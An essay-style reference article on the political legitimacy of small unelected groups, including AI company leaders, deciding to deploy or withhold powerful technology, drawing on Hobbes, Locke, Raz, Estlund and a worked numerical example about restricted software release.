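# Legitimacy of decisions by small unelected groups to deploy or withhold powerful technology

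## What the question is and what its terms mean

A small group sometimes decides for everyone else whether a powerful technology is used. The group may be a company board with a new AI system to sell, or a war cabinet with a new weapon. Most people affected by the decision had no part in choosing the group and cannot remove it. Whether the group has the right to decide is a question about its legitimacy. Political philosophers have asked that question for centuries, mostly about states.

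Anderson Cooper interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on the CBS programme "60 Minutes" in a segment that aired on 16 November 2025. Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of the rival company OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Amodei also said he was uneasy that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation.

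Rogelberg's story on the interview first ran on Monday 17 November 2025, and Quartz reported that the interview had aired on a Sunday evening. Many people who shared it in late 2026 thought it was more recent. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), an opinion column published on 30 November, placed it "earlier this month". 60 Minutes also replayed the exchange in its farewell video for Cooper. Amodei went further in September 2026, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, where he called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology and said he would favour some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments.

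### Four questions about one decision

No public election put Amodei or Altman in his post, but that doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong, since nobody elects surgeons or newspaper editors either. We need to separate four questions that people tend to ask together: whether the decision was legal, whether it was wise given what the deciders could have known at the time, whether they had the right to make it, and whether the people it affected accepted it.

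Whether a decision is legal, wise, accepted or legitimate are separate questions, and their answers can differ even in small matters. Suppose the owner of a block of flats cuts down the old lime tree in the courtyard. The felling is legal, because she owns the land and no preservation order covers the tree, and it is probably wise, because a surveyor had found rot in the trunk. The tenants are furious and do not accept it. Her ownership and the surveyor's finding do not settle whether she had the right to decide without asking people who had lived around that tree for thirty years. Now suppose the tenants were content, but only because she had falsely told them that the council ordered the felling. Everyone would accept the decision, but acceptance based on a lie would not show that she had the right to make it.

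Each question has its own term. A person or body has *legal authority* when valid law, a constitution, a charter or a contract gives them the power to decide. The owner had this authority over the tree. AI companies had a good deal of it at the time of the interview. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies and their leaders largely to police themselves.

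*De facto power* is the ability to make a decision take effect, with or without the right to make it. It can exist without legal authority, and legal authority can exist without it. A thief who copies an AI model can run it with no legal authority. A court can order a company to withdraw a program, but the order may not reach the copies that thousands of users have already saved.

*Legitimacy*, used without an adjective, is the moral right to make a decision for others. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief of those affected that someone made the decision rightfully, and it is what surveys and experiments measure.

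### Belief in a right, and the right itself

Social scientists and philosophers have long used the word "legitimacy" for both of these last two things, which causes a good deal of confusion. The sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets it out, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it have a certain faith in it. That faith has three main sources: tradition, when people trust the order because it is old; charisma, when they have faith in the person who rules; and legality, when they trust rules that work rationally. Weber used the concept to explain behaviour, which he thought was steadier when it came from faith in an order than from self-interest or habit.

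Weber had political orders in mind, but his sources of legitimacy also exist inside companies. Employees who follow a founder because they believe in him personally are responding to charisma, and a director who accepts the founder's decision because the bylaws give the founder the authority to make it is responding to legality. Neither reason establishes whether people outside the company ought to tolerate his decisions.

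That "ought" belongs to the normative concept of legitimacy, which sets a standard that power has to meet regardless of what people believe. Philosophers disagree about what the standard is and how legitimacy relates to justice. John Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so institutions can be legitimate and unjust, but just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit holds that a state can also be illegitimate while imposing a perfectly just social order, if it imposes that order in the wrong way. If Pettit is right, a small group of experts or a private company could make an excellent decision about a technology and still wrong the people it decided for.

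Thomas Hobbes held that anyone able to keep public order and secure obedience is thereby justified in ruling, and that no further question of right arises so long as the sovereign protects its subjects. Most later philosophers have rejected that view. Even if it were correct, it would offer little support to a company, because companies do not keep public order.

A more troublesome objection is that the two concepts are less separate than their definitions suggest. David Beetham argued that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. People have views about particular rulers and about what would justify any ruler, so they can favour a regime that fails their own standard. Jürgen Habermas objected that general theories of justification are too abstract to capture the forms that rule has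 taken in history, while a purely historical understanding provides no standard for judging them. Tommie Shelby pointed out that oppressed minorities often see their institutions as illegitimate, and are right to. A survey that reports only the majority's view would miss these minorities' judgments.

These objections are good reason to take people's beliefs seriously as evidence, especially their beliefs about what would count as a justification. But they do not show that a poll can grant authority. The tenants who believed the story about the council still had a complaint once they learned the truth.

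### A permission to act and a right to be obeyed

"The right to decide" is ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it is a permission, meaning that the decider does no wrong by acting. In its strongest sense, it means that other people have a duty to do as the decider says.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* illustrates the thin sense with an army that occupies a territory during a just war. The army may rightly coerce the inhabitants, but they need not owe it obedience, and some of them may be justified in trying to escape. The opposite extreme is a full right to rule, under which citizens owe obedience because the authority has issued a command, whatever they think of that command. On the most demanding view, they must also set other considerations aside, much as they would for a promise. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday is not free to weigh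 the promise against a nice day at the beach.

A duty not to interfere falls between these two. Foreign governments usually owe a legitimate state only this duty. Inside a state, it is harder to separate from a duty to obey, because disobedience often interferes. For example, a baseball player who ignores the umpire's rulings also stops the umpire from doing his job.

An AI company that releases a model doesn't give the general public orders, so it hardly needs a right to be obeyed. It seems to need something more like a permission to expose other people to a risk, or to refuse them a benefit. Such a permission can still require a weighty moral reason, as it did for the occupying army, which needed one on the order of stopping another country's aggression. A bare permission also binds nobody else, so if a company has only a permission to release its model, a legislature does not wrong it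 by forbidding the next release.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority distinguishes the theoretical authority of an expert, who gives people reasons to believe something, from the practical authority of someone who can impose duties. A layman is free to ignore an expert's advice. The engineers who built a model may know more about its dangers than anyone else, which is an excellent reason to believe them about those dangers, but a separate argument is needed to justify their deciding for everyone.

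### Small, unelected, unaccountable

Critics of AI companies often run these three adjectives together. They name separate properties, and a group can have one without the others.

All three depend on the *affected population*, meaning everyone who bears the foreseeable benefits or risks of a decision, inside or outside the decider's country. A group is small relative to that population, so seven directors whose choice affects a hundred million people are a small group, while seven people choosing a restaurant for themselves are not. Whether a group is elected also depends on the affected population. The directors' shareholders may well have voted for them, but the hundred million did not. Similarly, an elected government is unelected with respect to the foreigners its decisions affect.

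*Accountability* means having to give reasons to someone who can judge them and impose a consequence. Publishing a report is not enough if its readers cannot act on it. An unelected group can still be accountable. For example, voters do not choose the few members of the US Federal Reserve's board, who move interest rates for the whole country. But the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, the chair testifies before Congress, and Congress can rewrite the law that gives the board its powers. The board has *derived authority*, which is authority passed down from a body that itself has a right to decide for the people affected. An elected official can also lack accountability for a decision. If a president alone can order a nuclear strike, nobody could hold him to account in the minutes available.

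A *small unelected group* is a few decision-makers whom the affected population did not choose and cannot remove. The term covers a company board, a controlling shareholder, or a viceroy such as the one who took India into war in 1939. Whether such a group is also unaccountable has to be determined case by case.

A Townhall column defends unelected AI executives such as Amodei and Altman. It argues that they should not be elected because they already answer to the free market, which punishes bad risks, and to a government whose job is to regulate the effects of what they build. In the column's view, a public that voted on every advance would let fear decide and would soon stop advancing. The column also argues that a vote can confer legitimacy without ensuring competence, which an economy depends on.

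The distinction between legitimacy and competence is sound, and markets do impose consequences, but they do so on behalf of customers. According to CBS News, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from roughly 300,000 businesses. People who bear a risk from the product without buying it cannot penalise the company by taking their business elsewhere. Congress could act at any time, but at the date of the interview it had passed no law on safety testing. Townhall also grants that democracy has a place in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. People who agree about democracy can therefore still disagree about the central question, which is whether releasing a powerful AI model is an exercise of power over others or the sale of a product.

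Giving the decision to a government instead of the company would not resolve the question of legitimacy either. Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that he feared a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

### Releasing, holding back, and decisions that nobody can undo

To *deploy* a technology is to put it into use, whether publicly, for selected customers or only inside the organisation that made it. Internal use can be extensive. By the time of the "60 Minutes" interview, Claude was helping to write 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. To *withhold* a technology is to keep a working technology from some or all of those who want it. *Restricted release* means giving the technology to chosen users and withholding it from everyone else, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model among the most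 capable of its time).

Withholding a powerful technology can harm people, as deploying it can. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that the capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that could help make vaccines. Withholding a model with these capabilities therefore protects some people but leaves others without a treatment they might have had. Releasing it only to selected users also raises a question of fairness, because those users gain an advantage over everyone else.

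Some of these decisions cannot be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the trained model work, anyone can keep a copy, and no later vote or court order will bring every copy back. Irreversibility matters especially for legitimacy because most accountability works after the event. Voters remove a government, or a board dismisses its chief executive, and the successors repair what they can. When no repair is possible, removing the deciders only punishes them, so any check on them has to come before they act.

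Irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait, because people may die for lack of a medicine before the company withholding it decides to release it. And a group that withholds a technology may have less control than it thinks. One of Amodei's reasons for opposing an outright ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) was that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build it anyway.

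The evidence on whether small unelected groups may rightly decide to deploy or withhold powerful technology comes from philosophical argument, formal models and statistics, histories of earlier technologies and of rulers who took populations into war, the record of frontier AI decisions up to December 2026, and surveys and experiments on what people accept. Only the philosophical argument is directly about the right to decide. The other kinds of evidence supply facts necessary for that argument, such as how well small groups choose and whether anyone was able to stop them.

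## Why legal authority may not be enough

When a company releases a risky product, its directors can usually show that the company's charter let them approve it and that no law forbade the sale. Many people think this makes the decision legitimate. In their view, critics are free to campaign for a new law, but until they get one, they should let the people with legal authority decide.

### The case for stopping at the law

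Thomas Hobbes gave this position its most extreme defence. He held that people who cannot protect themselves agree with one another to obey a sovereign who can. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he argued that every subject then counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does, so no subject can accuse the sovereign of injustice. People who opposed the sovereign or were never asked must also submit, or return to a condition of war in which anyone may kill them without injustice. In the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes gave a conqueror the same rights as a sovereign whom the people had set up themselves, including the right to make all the laws and decide when to go to war.

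As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hobbes's view leaves no distinction between effective and legitimate authority, so the sovereign's permission would give a company all the right it needed. But his argument seems to depend on the claim that any ruler is better than none, which A. John Simmons rejects in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). Life without a state might well be insecure, but life under a cruel tyrant whom nobody can challenge could be worse.

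A better defence of legality appeals to the rule of law and doesn't require us to think well of every ruler. People who disagree about what is just still have to live together. If they settle in advance who decides what, they can make plans and avoid fighting over each decision. John Locke, in the *Second Treatise* of 1689, argued that rulers should govern by standing, publicly known laws, so that the people know their duty and the rulers stay within limits. John Horton, in *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi*, describes arrangements that people accept as a basis for living in peace, although none of them would have chosen them or thinks they are right.

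On this view, power belongs to an office, whatever the merits of the person who holds it. Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) considers a legal system that has authority because it lets people coordinate their expectations and projects. If its rules say that an office should go to the wisest candidate but someone else gets it by mistake, that person still has the authority, though the wisest candidate has grounds for complaint.

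Defenders of the rule of law can also fairly ask anyone who wants to override a lawful decision on moral grounds where they got the power to do so. Yuan (2023), in *The Exclusionary Power of Political Directives*, imagines a civil servant, Mary, who pays government money to a programme that brings hot meals to old people. The government has cut the programme's budget, and Mary knows the cut is wrong. If morality requires her to resign rather than pay the smaller sum, it also requires everyone who might replace her to resign. Eventually the civil servants force the government to restore the money. Yuan says that if this became normal, the rule of benevolent civil servants would replace democracy and the rule of law.

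The same reasoning applies to an engineer who thinks her company is wrong to withhold an AI model that can design medicines, and who secretly publishes its weights. By publishing them, she alone makes a decision for everyone, although she objects to a few directors doing so.

This is a strong argument against taking matters into one's own hands, but it supports the directors less. Yuan starts from decisions already considered legitimate, such as a democratic government's budget, and asks what people owe them. She doesn't argue that every lawful decision is legitimate. Mary was also carrying out a decision that an elected government had made on behalf of its citizens, whereas a board that approves a product no legislature has considered is making the decision itself.

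### A valid law and a right to rule

Legal positivism is the view that a rule is law because of where it came from, for example because a parliament passed it, and not because it is a good rule. H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, two of its leading defenders, did not conclude from this that people should respect whatever the law says. For a positivist, a court can establish that a statute is valid without deciding whether anyone ought to obey it. The pass laws of apartheid South Africa, which restricted where black people could live and travel, were valid law, but their validity did not settle whether black South Africans had a duty to obey them.

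*Authority, plurality and anarchist scepticism* observes that people in power claim a right to rule and say that others have a duty to obey. That claim can be false, so we have to ask whether they have the right. Arthur Applbaum, a Harvard professor, told Harvard Magazine that Americans tend to skip this question and assume that a government must be legitimate if it came to power through the correct steps.

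Simmons distinguishes the justification of a state from its legitimacy. Justifying a state means answering the anarchist's claim that no state is morally acceptable or worth having. A general argument can do this, for instance by showing that states of a certain kind keep people safe without violating their rights. Legitimacy, in his sense, is a particular state's right to impose duties on a particular person, to have her comply and to use force if she won't. On his account, that right has to come from something that happened between the state and that person, which following the correct legal steps leaves out.

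Simmons illustrates the difference with Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory and does not redistribute their property. Nozick thought such a state could be justified. But if outsiders imposed one on a people by force, it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would. Similarly, Simmons argues that lawfulness is a good quality in a regime but does not obviously, on its own, give it a right to rule anyone. In the same way, being skilled and licensed does not entitle a gardener to prune your hedge without asking and then charge you for it.

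Simmons uses "legitimacy" to mean a right to be obeyed. He notes that some philosophers treat it as a mere permission, which brings it much closer to justification. A company that needs only permission to expose people to a small risk could therefore do much to establish its legitimacy by showing that its product is useful and safe. This would be harder if the risk were large and the people exposed to it had no say.

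Locke argued that nobody comes under another person's political power without consenting to it. He also thought that people would never consent to a ruler against whom they had no appeal. He compared doing so to guarding against polecats and foxes while thinking it safe "to be devoured by Lions".

It is difficult to base legal authority on consent, because hardly anyone has agreed to be governed. Locke argued that people consent tacitly when they enjoy the benefits of living under a government. David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, objects that people could then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of asking for consent. If real consent is required, very few governments have a right to rule most of their citizens, or any such right to pass on to a company. Otherwise, a legislature's right to decide for people needs another basis, such as their equal say in choosing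 it. Either way, a company that defends itself by pointing to the law has to explain what gave the lawmakers their right.

### The four links of derived authority

Few officials claim a right to rule in their own person. They claim derived authority, which they received from a body that had the right to decide. Imagine that a minister licenses a company to seed the clouds over a dry province to make them rain. For the company to have derived authority, four things must be true:

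1. A law empowers the decider. Here, a Weather Act allows the minister to license rainmaking, and the company keeps to its licence.
2. A public body made that law. The national parliament passed the Weather Act.
3. That body has the right to decide for the affected population. The farmers under the clouds vote in parliamentary elections.
4. The decision lies within what the body could delegate. Parliament may let a minister and a company decide when to make it rain.

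A company that seeds clouds in a month its licence doesn't cover has plainly exceeded its powers. The case is harder if parliament passed no law on rainmaking because it never imagined that anyone could make rain. The company's lawyers can then correctly say that nothing forbids it. Locke's discussion of delegation suggests a reply. He held that a legislature's power comes from a grant by the people and can be "no other, than what that positive Grant conveyed". The same reasoning extends to anyone with delegated power. If parliament never thought about rainmaking, it can hardly have given the company the power to decide to make rain.

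The lawyers could answer that parliament did decide something when it passed general laws on property and companies. Those laws leave people free to do whatever no law forbids, and parliament knew that people would keep inventing things. That is a good answer for a new kind of umbrella. But this general freedom is easier to defend when courts can compensate the victims and parliament can step in later, and neither helps much if the first storm drowns a village. The meaning of parliament's silence can also change over time. Parliament has made a decision if it learns about rainmaking, debates it and votes to leave it alone, but not if it is too divided to vote.

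Sometimes a law exists but was not made by a proper lawmaker. The minister might close parliament and issue the Weather Act as his own decree. Locke denied that such an edict could bind anyone, because only the legislature the public had chosen could make law. A company that relies on its own charter has a similar problem. The founders' charter can bind the directors and shareholders who joined on its terms. The farmers never joined, so the charter cannot give even a wise and public-spirited committee authority over them.

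Even a parliament that passed the Act properly may lack the right to decide for everyone affected. The clouds over the province might otherwise have drifted across the border and watered crops in the next country, whose farmers have no vote in the parliament that allowed a company to take their rain. The Viceroy's legal power to take India into war in 1939 had a similar flaw, since it came from a parliament in London that Indians at home could not vote for. In Simmons's account, a state that lacks a right over people has none to entrust to its government. He also allows that a state can be legitimate towards some of the people it rules and not others. The company may likewise have derived authority over the province's own farmers but none over their neighbours.

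International respect for a state's sovereignty does not establish that its decisions are legitimate. *The Asymmetry of Legitimacy* (van der Vossen, 2012) argues that a state's right against outside interference protects it even in some matters where its right over its own subjects gives it no power to act. So a government might have a duty not to meddle in how a neighbouring country runs its water supply, but it would not follow that the country may take its neighbours' water.

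Finally, parliament might try to give away a power it doesn't have. Suppose the Weather Act lets the company choose which valleys to flood. Locke thought that nobody can transfer more power than he has. No individual has arbitrary power over anyone's life, so the people cannot have given that power to their legislature, and the legislature cannot give it to a company. Locke also thought that someone can have absolute power for one purpose and none for another. For example, a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, but not to give him a penny.

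Locke held that a legislature may never hand its lawmaking power to anyone else. Modern states don't follow him, and their agencies write detailed rules on subjects such as aircraft and food. The usual defence is that the legislature sets the agency's purpose and can take the power back. This defence is much weaker when the agency can use the power to do something irreversible.

### Why being right does not mend a broken link

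A company without derived authority may reply that its engineers understood the technology better than anyone and made the correct decision. Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Even Jason Brennan, who favours giving knowledgeable people more political power, agrees that a nutritionist may not force you to follow a diet just because she knows it would be good for you. He says this in a passage that appears in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, and he bases his own case for rule by the knowledgeable on a different premise.

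Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. His objection is about whether those people can justify their power to everyone else. Suppose one religion is true and you don't follow it. If knowledge gave people a right to rule, its believers would have the right to rule you, even though you have no idea that they are right. Estlund concludes that a justification for political power has to be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Mistaken views can be qualified, but crazy or vicious ones are not, so a racist's objection to equality doesn't count. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applied this to a proposal to give extra votes to graduates or economists. His argument required only that a reasonable citizen could doubt the economists' judgment, not that anyone should.

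The economist Bryan Caplan criticized Estlund's test of general acceptability in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He wrote that the test comes very close to assuming that democracy is right, and that "because I know best" seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us".

Estlund doesn't think that numbers or fairness are sufficient either, so the complaint about numbers doesn't apply to his position. If fairness were all that mattered, we could replace elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally because no one can affect the result. Nobody would accept that, and Estlund thinks this is because we expect voters to make better decisions than a coin. His model is the jury. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth.

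The complaint about circularity is harder to answer. Viehoff notes that critics have asked whether there is any principled way to tell qualified views from disqualified ones, and he offers an argument against rule by experts that doesn't need the distinction. Obeying an expert makes sense if it saves us from our own mistakes, but we have to be able to tell who the expert is and what her instructions require. When that is as hard as answering the original question, obedience doesn't help. This seems right about politics in general, but it applies less well to a narrow technical question, such as whether a chemical is poisonous, where outsiders can check the experts' record.

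Viehoff also suggests that legitimacy is fundamentally a right to err, meaning a right to make mistakes that harm interests other people's rights would normally protect. Someone who always decided correctly would have little use for it. *Legitimate Injustice and Acting for Others* (Viehoff, 2022) begins with police officers who arrest an innocent suspect in good faith. Most people think we may not injure the officers to protect the suspect. But if a private person made the same arrest, just as sincerely and with equally reliable judgment, we could use force to stop her.

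His explanation is that officials sometimes act on their subjects' behalf and only for their sake, so it is fair for the subjects to bear some of the harm from the officials' mistakes. He thinks this condition is demanding and that many existing legal and political institutions don't meet it. A company that releases a product partly for its own profit would find it even harder to meet. The right to err matters mainly when the company turns out to be wrong, and then it can't tell the people it harmed that the harm was fairly theirs to bear.

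### Good decisions held up by procedure

Requiring a small group to get its authority from others before it acts can sound perverse. A small laboratory might have a working vaccine during an epidemic, while the agency that could approve it won't meet for six weeks. If the laboratory has to wait for the agency's authority, people will die for the sake of a procedure. A theory that requires the wait seems to give more weight to who decides than to what happens to everyone.

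One reply is that emergencies have always been an exception. Yuan thinks legitimate decisions exclude many of the ordinary reasons for disobeying them, but not necessity. It may be permissible, for example, to break into an empty cabin to survive a storm. She also describes Robert, a murderer who escapes from prison because a gang is about to assault him and the guards have ignored his warnings. He gives himself up once the danger has passed. Courts are open to excusing people like Robert, but they would not excuse Ian, an innocent man who escapes to publicise his case on television, even though Ian has suffered the greater wrong. The laboratory's case looks like Robert's if the deaths are imminent and it has already gone to the agency. Even then, necessity would excuse this one release without giving the laboratory a standing power to decide which vaccines people get.

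Someone can also believe that the laboratory did a good thing, and even that it should have acted as it did, while denying that it had a general right to decide for others. On this view, the laboratory would owe the public an explanation and would owe compensation to anyone the vaccine injured.

These replies work for emergencies, but they don't fully answer the objection. Most new technologies arrive without an emergency, and many affect people in dozens of countries. If a legislature representing each of those people had to consider the matter first, nobody could publish a useful program or sell a new medicine abroad. This is good reason to think that derived authority isn't the only source of a right to decide and that small risks need less of a warrant than large ones, but it doesn't show that large risks need none.

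### What legality still contributes

Legal authority matters even if every objection to it is right. When the law specifies in advance who will decide, people know whom to petition beforehand and whom to sue afterwards. It also stops deciders from judging the extent of their own powers, which was Locke's main complaint about absolute monarchs. In a democracy, a law that expressly gives someone a decision is also evidence of a right to make it, at least with respect to the country's own citizens, whose representatives chose who would decide.

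For the same reasons, illegality normally counts against legitimacy. Someone who breaks a law passed by an elected legislature substitutes her own judgment for a decision her fellow citizens made together. She also takes advantage of everyone who disagreed with the law but obeyed it, such as a rival company that held back its product and lost customers.

The presumption in favor of obeying the law is only as strong as the lawmakers' right to make it. Indians who defied the Viceroy's orders broke the law, but neither they nor their representatives had made it. A company that ignored a safety law in its own democratic country would be overriding a decision in which its directors had a say, since they could have voted, lobbied and gone to court like everyone else.

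## What could give a few people the right to decide for many

Philosophers have proposed at least six things, beyond legal authority, that could give a small group the right to decide for strangers. The group might have the consent of the people affected, or it might help them do what they already have reason to do. It might act for an assembly in which everyone has an equal vote, or under rules that every reasonable person could accept. It might have given everyone affected a say. Or there might be an emergency that leaves no time to consult them.

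Philosophers worked out most of these answers for states, so applying them to a company takes some adjustment. A single case with invented figures makes them easier to compare.

### Nine directors and a program that finds faults

The nine directors of a software company have a program that finds and repairs faults in the systems that run power grids, waterworks and hospitals. No law forbids them to sell it, and no other company has anything like it. If they sell it to anyone who wants it, fewer hospitals will lose power, saving an expected 200 lives a year. But the program could also be used to find faults to exploit, so general release carries a 1 per cent chance each year of an infrastructure failure that kills 50,000 people, an expected loss of 500 lives a year. Nine in ten of the people at risk live abroad.

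General release loses 300 more lives a year than it saves, so withholding the program is better. The directors could also license it to 50 firms of their choice. This saves only 80 lives a year, but fewer copies can leak, and the yearly chance of a failure falls to 0.1 per cent. The expected loss is then 50 lives a year, so restricted release is better than withholding by 30 lives a year.

That total doesn't show where the people live. Suppose the directors pick 45 of the 50 firms from their own country, because they know those firms and could easily sue them. Nine-tenths of the lives saved are then at home, but nine-tenths of the expected deaths are still abroad. People at home gain 67 lives a year (72 saved, 5 lost) and people abroad lose 37 (8 saved, 45 lost). If the directors picked firms according to where the people at risk live, both groups would gain.

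| Option | Net expected lives a year, at home | Net expected lives a year, abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, with benefits spread like the risks | −30 | −270 | −300 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 firms, 45 of them at home | +67 | −37 | +30 |
| 50 firms, spread like the people at risk | +3 | +27 | +30 |

The two lists of firms have the same total, so a board that compared only totals would have no reason to prefer either. But the list weighted toward firms in the directors' home country protects their compatriots at the expense of foreigners.

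The figures are also less reliable than they appear. General release breaks even at a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of failure, so a director who believed the chance was 0.3 per cent would vote to release. Whoever estimates the chance therefore largely makes the decision. A mistake would also be slow to show. Even if the chance were 1 per cent a year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years would pass without a failure, and throughout that time the directors would seem to have been right to release.

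### Consent

If nobody is born under anyone else's command, the most obvious way to get power over people without wronging them is to get their consent. The directors' customers agree to the risks described in the contract they sign, but the people who live near a customer's power station have made no such agreement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons thinks silence counts as tacit consent only under strict conditions: everyone must understand that silence means agreement, it must be clear when and how to object, and objecting must be neither difficult nor likely to bring great harm to the objector. A board meeting can satisfy these conditions when the chairman proposes a date and asks for objections. The silence of the power station's neighbours does not satisfy them, because nobody has asked the neighbours anything.

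Locke required much less for tacit consent. In his *Second Treatise of Government*, a person consents to a government by lodging in its territory for a week, or merely by travelling on its highway. But this consent applies only within the territory and lasts only while the person enjoys what the territory offers. Locke thought that foreigners who spend their whole lives in a country have to obey its laws but don't become members of it. He also denied that parents could bind their children. So even by Locke's generous standard, the people at risk abroad have not agreed to anything, and those who do agree can't agree for people born later.

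David Hume thought the standard was too generous even for a government and its own citizens. He compared the citizen to a man carried aboard a ship against his will. Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The encyclopedia says, however, that a terrible alternative doesn't always cancel an agreement. For example, a soldier who surrenders in return for his life still has to keep his word.

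Who asks for consent seems to matter more. Lea Brilmayer imagined a window washer who swings into the boardroom, proposes a date for the next meeting and calls for objections. Nobody objects, but nobody has agreed either, because the window washer had no standing to make the proposal. If the nine directors published a notice abroad that gave people thirty days to object to the program, silence would not count as agreement either.

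Requiring everyone's actual agreement creates the opposite problem, because people can refuse for bad reasons. If each person at risk had a veto, one man with a grudge against the company could block the release of a program that was certain to save thousands of lives. Consent theorists can reply that he acts wrongly, but his veto would still block the release.

Estlund has suggested a way round this, which he calls normative consent. In his example, a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant starts giving orders that will save many of the injured if nearly everyone helps. One passenger refuses, though he could help. Estlund argues that because refusing is wrong, the refusal has no effect, and the passenger has to obey just as if he had agreed. It is doubtful whether this still has much to do with the passenger's will.

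Normative consent wouldn't give the directors the right to choose general release, because people do nothing wrong when they refuse a program that is more likely to kill them than to save them. For the same reason, people abroad could refuse the home-heavy list of firms without doing wrong. Refusing the evenly spread list would be harder to justify, because that list makes them safer on average.

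Consent theory gives the public much less ground to object to withholding. Directors who withhold the program don't put anyone under their command or add to the dangers anyone already faces. The people it would have saved may think the directors callous, but they can't complain that the directors took power over them without their consent.

### Doing better by your own reasons

Joseph Raz gave consent only a small role in justifying authority. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that he thought consent could justify an authority that otherwise only just fell short, but could not generally justify one that had no other claim to legitimacy.

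Raz's main test is the *normal justification thesis*. A person has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by accepting and trying to follow her directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For instance, you have a reason to pay a fair share towards roads and hospitals, but you can't easily work out how much that is. If you accept the tax office's figure, you will probably come closer to paying your share than if you make up your own.

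Kirby sets out two further conditions. The first is that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons must be more important than deciding for yourself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for you than you would, but that doesn't give her authority over whom you marry. The second is that the authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to you, which is why Raz called his theory the service conception.

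The best argument for the theory is that people who obey a legitimate authority don't have to give up their own judgment. A walker who trusts a compass over her sense of direction is still using her judgment, since she decided that the compass was more reliable. Raz compared following an authority to relying on a technical device like this.

Of the accounts that apply outside emergencies, this one gives the nine directors the most support. Few of the people at risk can assess faults in grid software, and hardly anyone needs to do so personally to live what they consider a good life. If nine people meeting in private judge the danger at least as well as a larger body would, the public may do better to leave the matter to them. On these figures, that could justify a decision to withhold, but hardly a general release.

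The result is different for the 50 firms because the thesis applies to each person separately. If most firms on the list are home firms, someone at home does well to leave the decision to the directors but someone abroad does badly, so the same nine people could have authority over the first person and not the second. They would also fail Raz's condition about reasons if they chose the home firms because those firms paid more, since the company's income is not a reason that applies to the people at risk.

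Viehoff's worry about whether people can recognise the expert applies here too, and Raz later wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". If he meant this as a strict condition, a secret estimate of the danger would not be enough, and the directors would have to open it to inspectors whom people abroad had reason to trust. Kirby argues that Raz's texts support both reading it as a strict condition and not doing so. He thinks Raz has to choose between keeping the condition, which lets him say that people under authority still rely on their own judgment, and dropping it, which lets him defend a government that acts on true beliefs about the good life that its citizens don't share.

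Many critics think Raz's normal justification thesis is fundamentally mistaken. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that it supplies "reasons of the wrong kind", much as Estlund objects that knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss. Scott Hershovitz's *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. In a democracy, he points out, the people who make binding decisions aren't sharply separated from the people who must follow them.

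In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz addressed the complaint that he had overlooked a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considered whether consent or membership of a community could create one. As Kirby reads him, such bonds matter only in marginal cases. This reply is more convincing for technical directives that resemble advice than for decisions that endanger one group to benefit another. The people abroad could accept that the directors' estimate was excellent and still ask why the directors get to choose whom to protect.

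### An equal say

Theorists of democratic equality would let the people at risk answer that question themselves. People share power grids and other things, and they disagree about how to run them. Nobody can get everything they want without someone else losing out, so the fair solution is to give everyone an equal vote and a real chance to join the discussion beforehand. The losers then have to comply with the result. Peter Singer argued that if they refused, they would put themselves in the position of dictators over everyone else.

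Thomas Christiano grounds this argument in equal concern for everyone's interests, while Niko Kolodny starts from people's interest in not being anyone's inferior. On his view, people without an equal opportunity to influence political decisions are inferior to those who make them, however kind the decision-makers are. Nine directors who decide how much danger millions of people should live with would be treating their own judgment as worth more than everyone else's, even if they chose well.

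But a fair vote can have terrible results. The voters might choose general release, and 300 more people a year would die than if the program had stayed in the company's safe. Why should giving everyone an equal say matter more than those lives?

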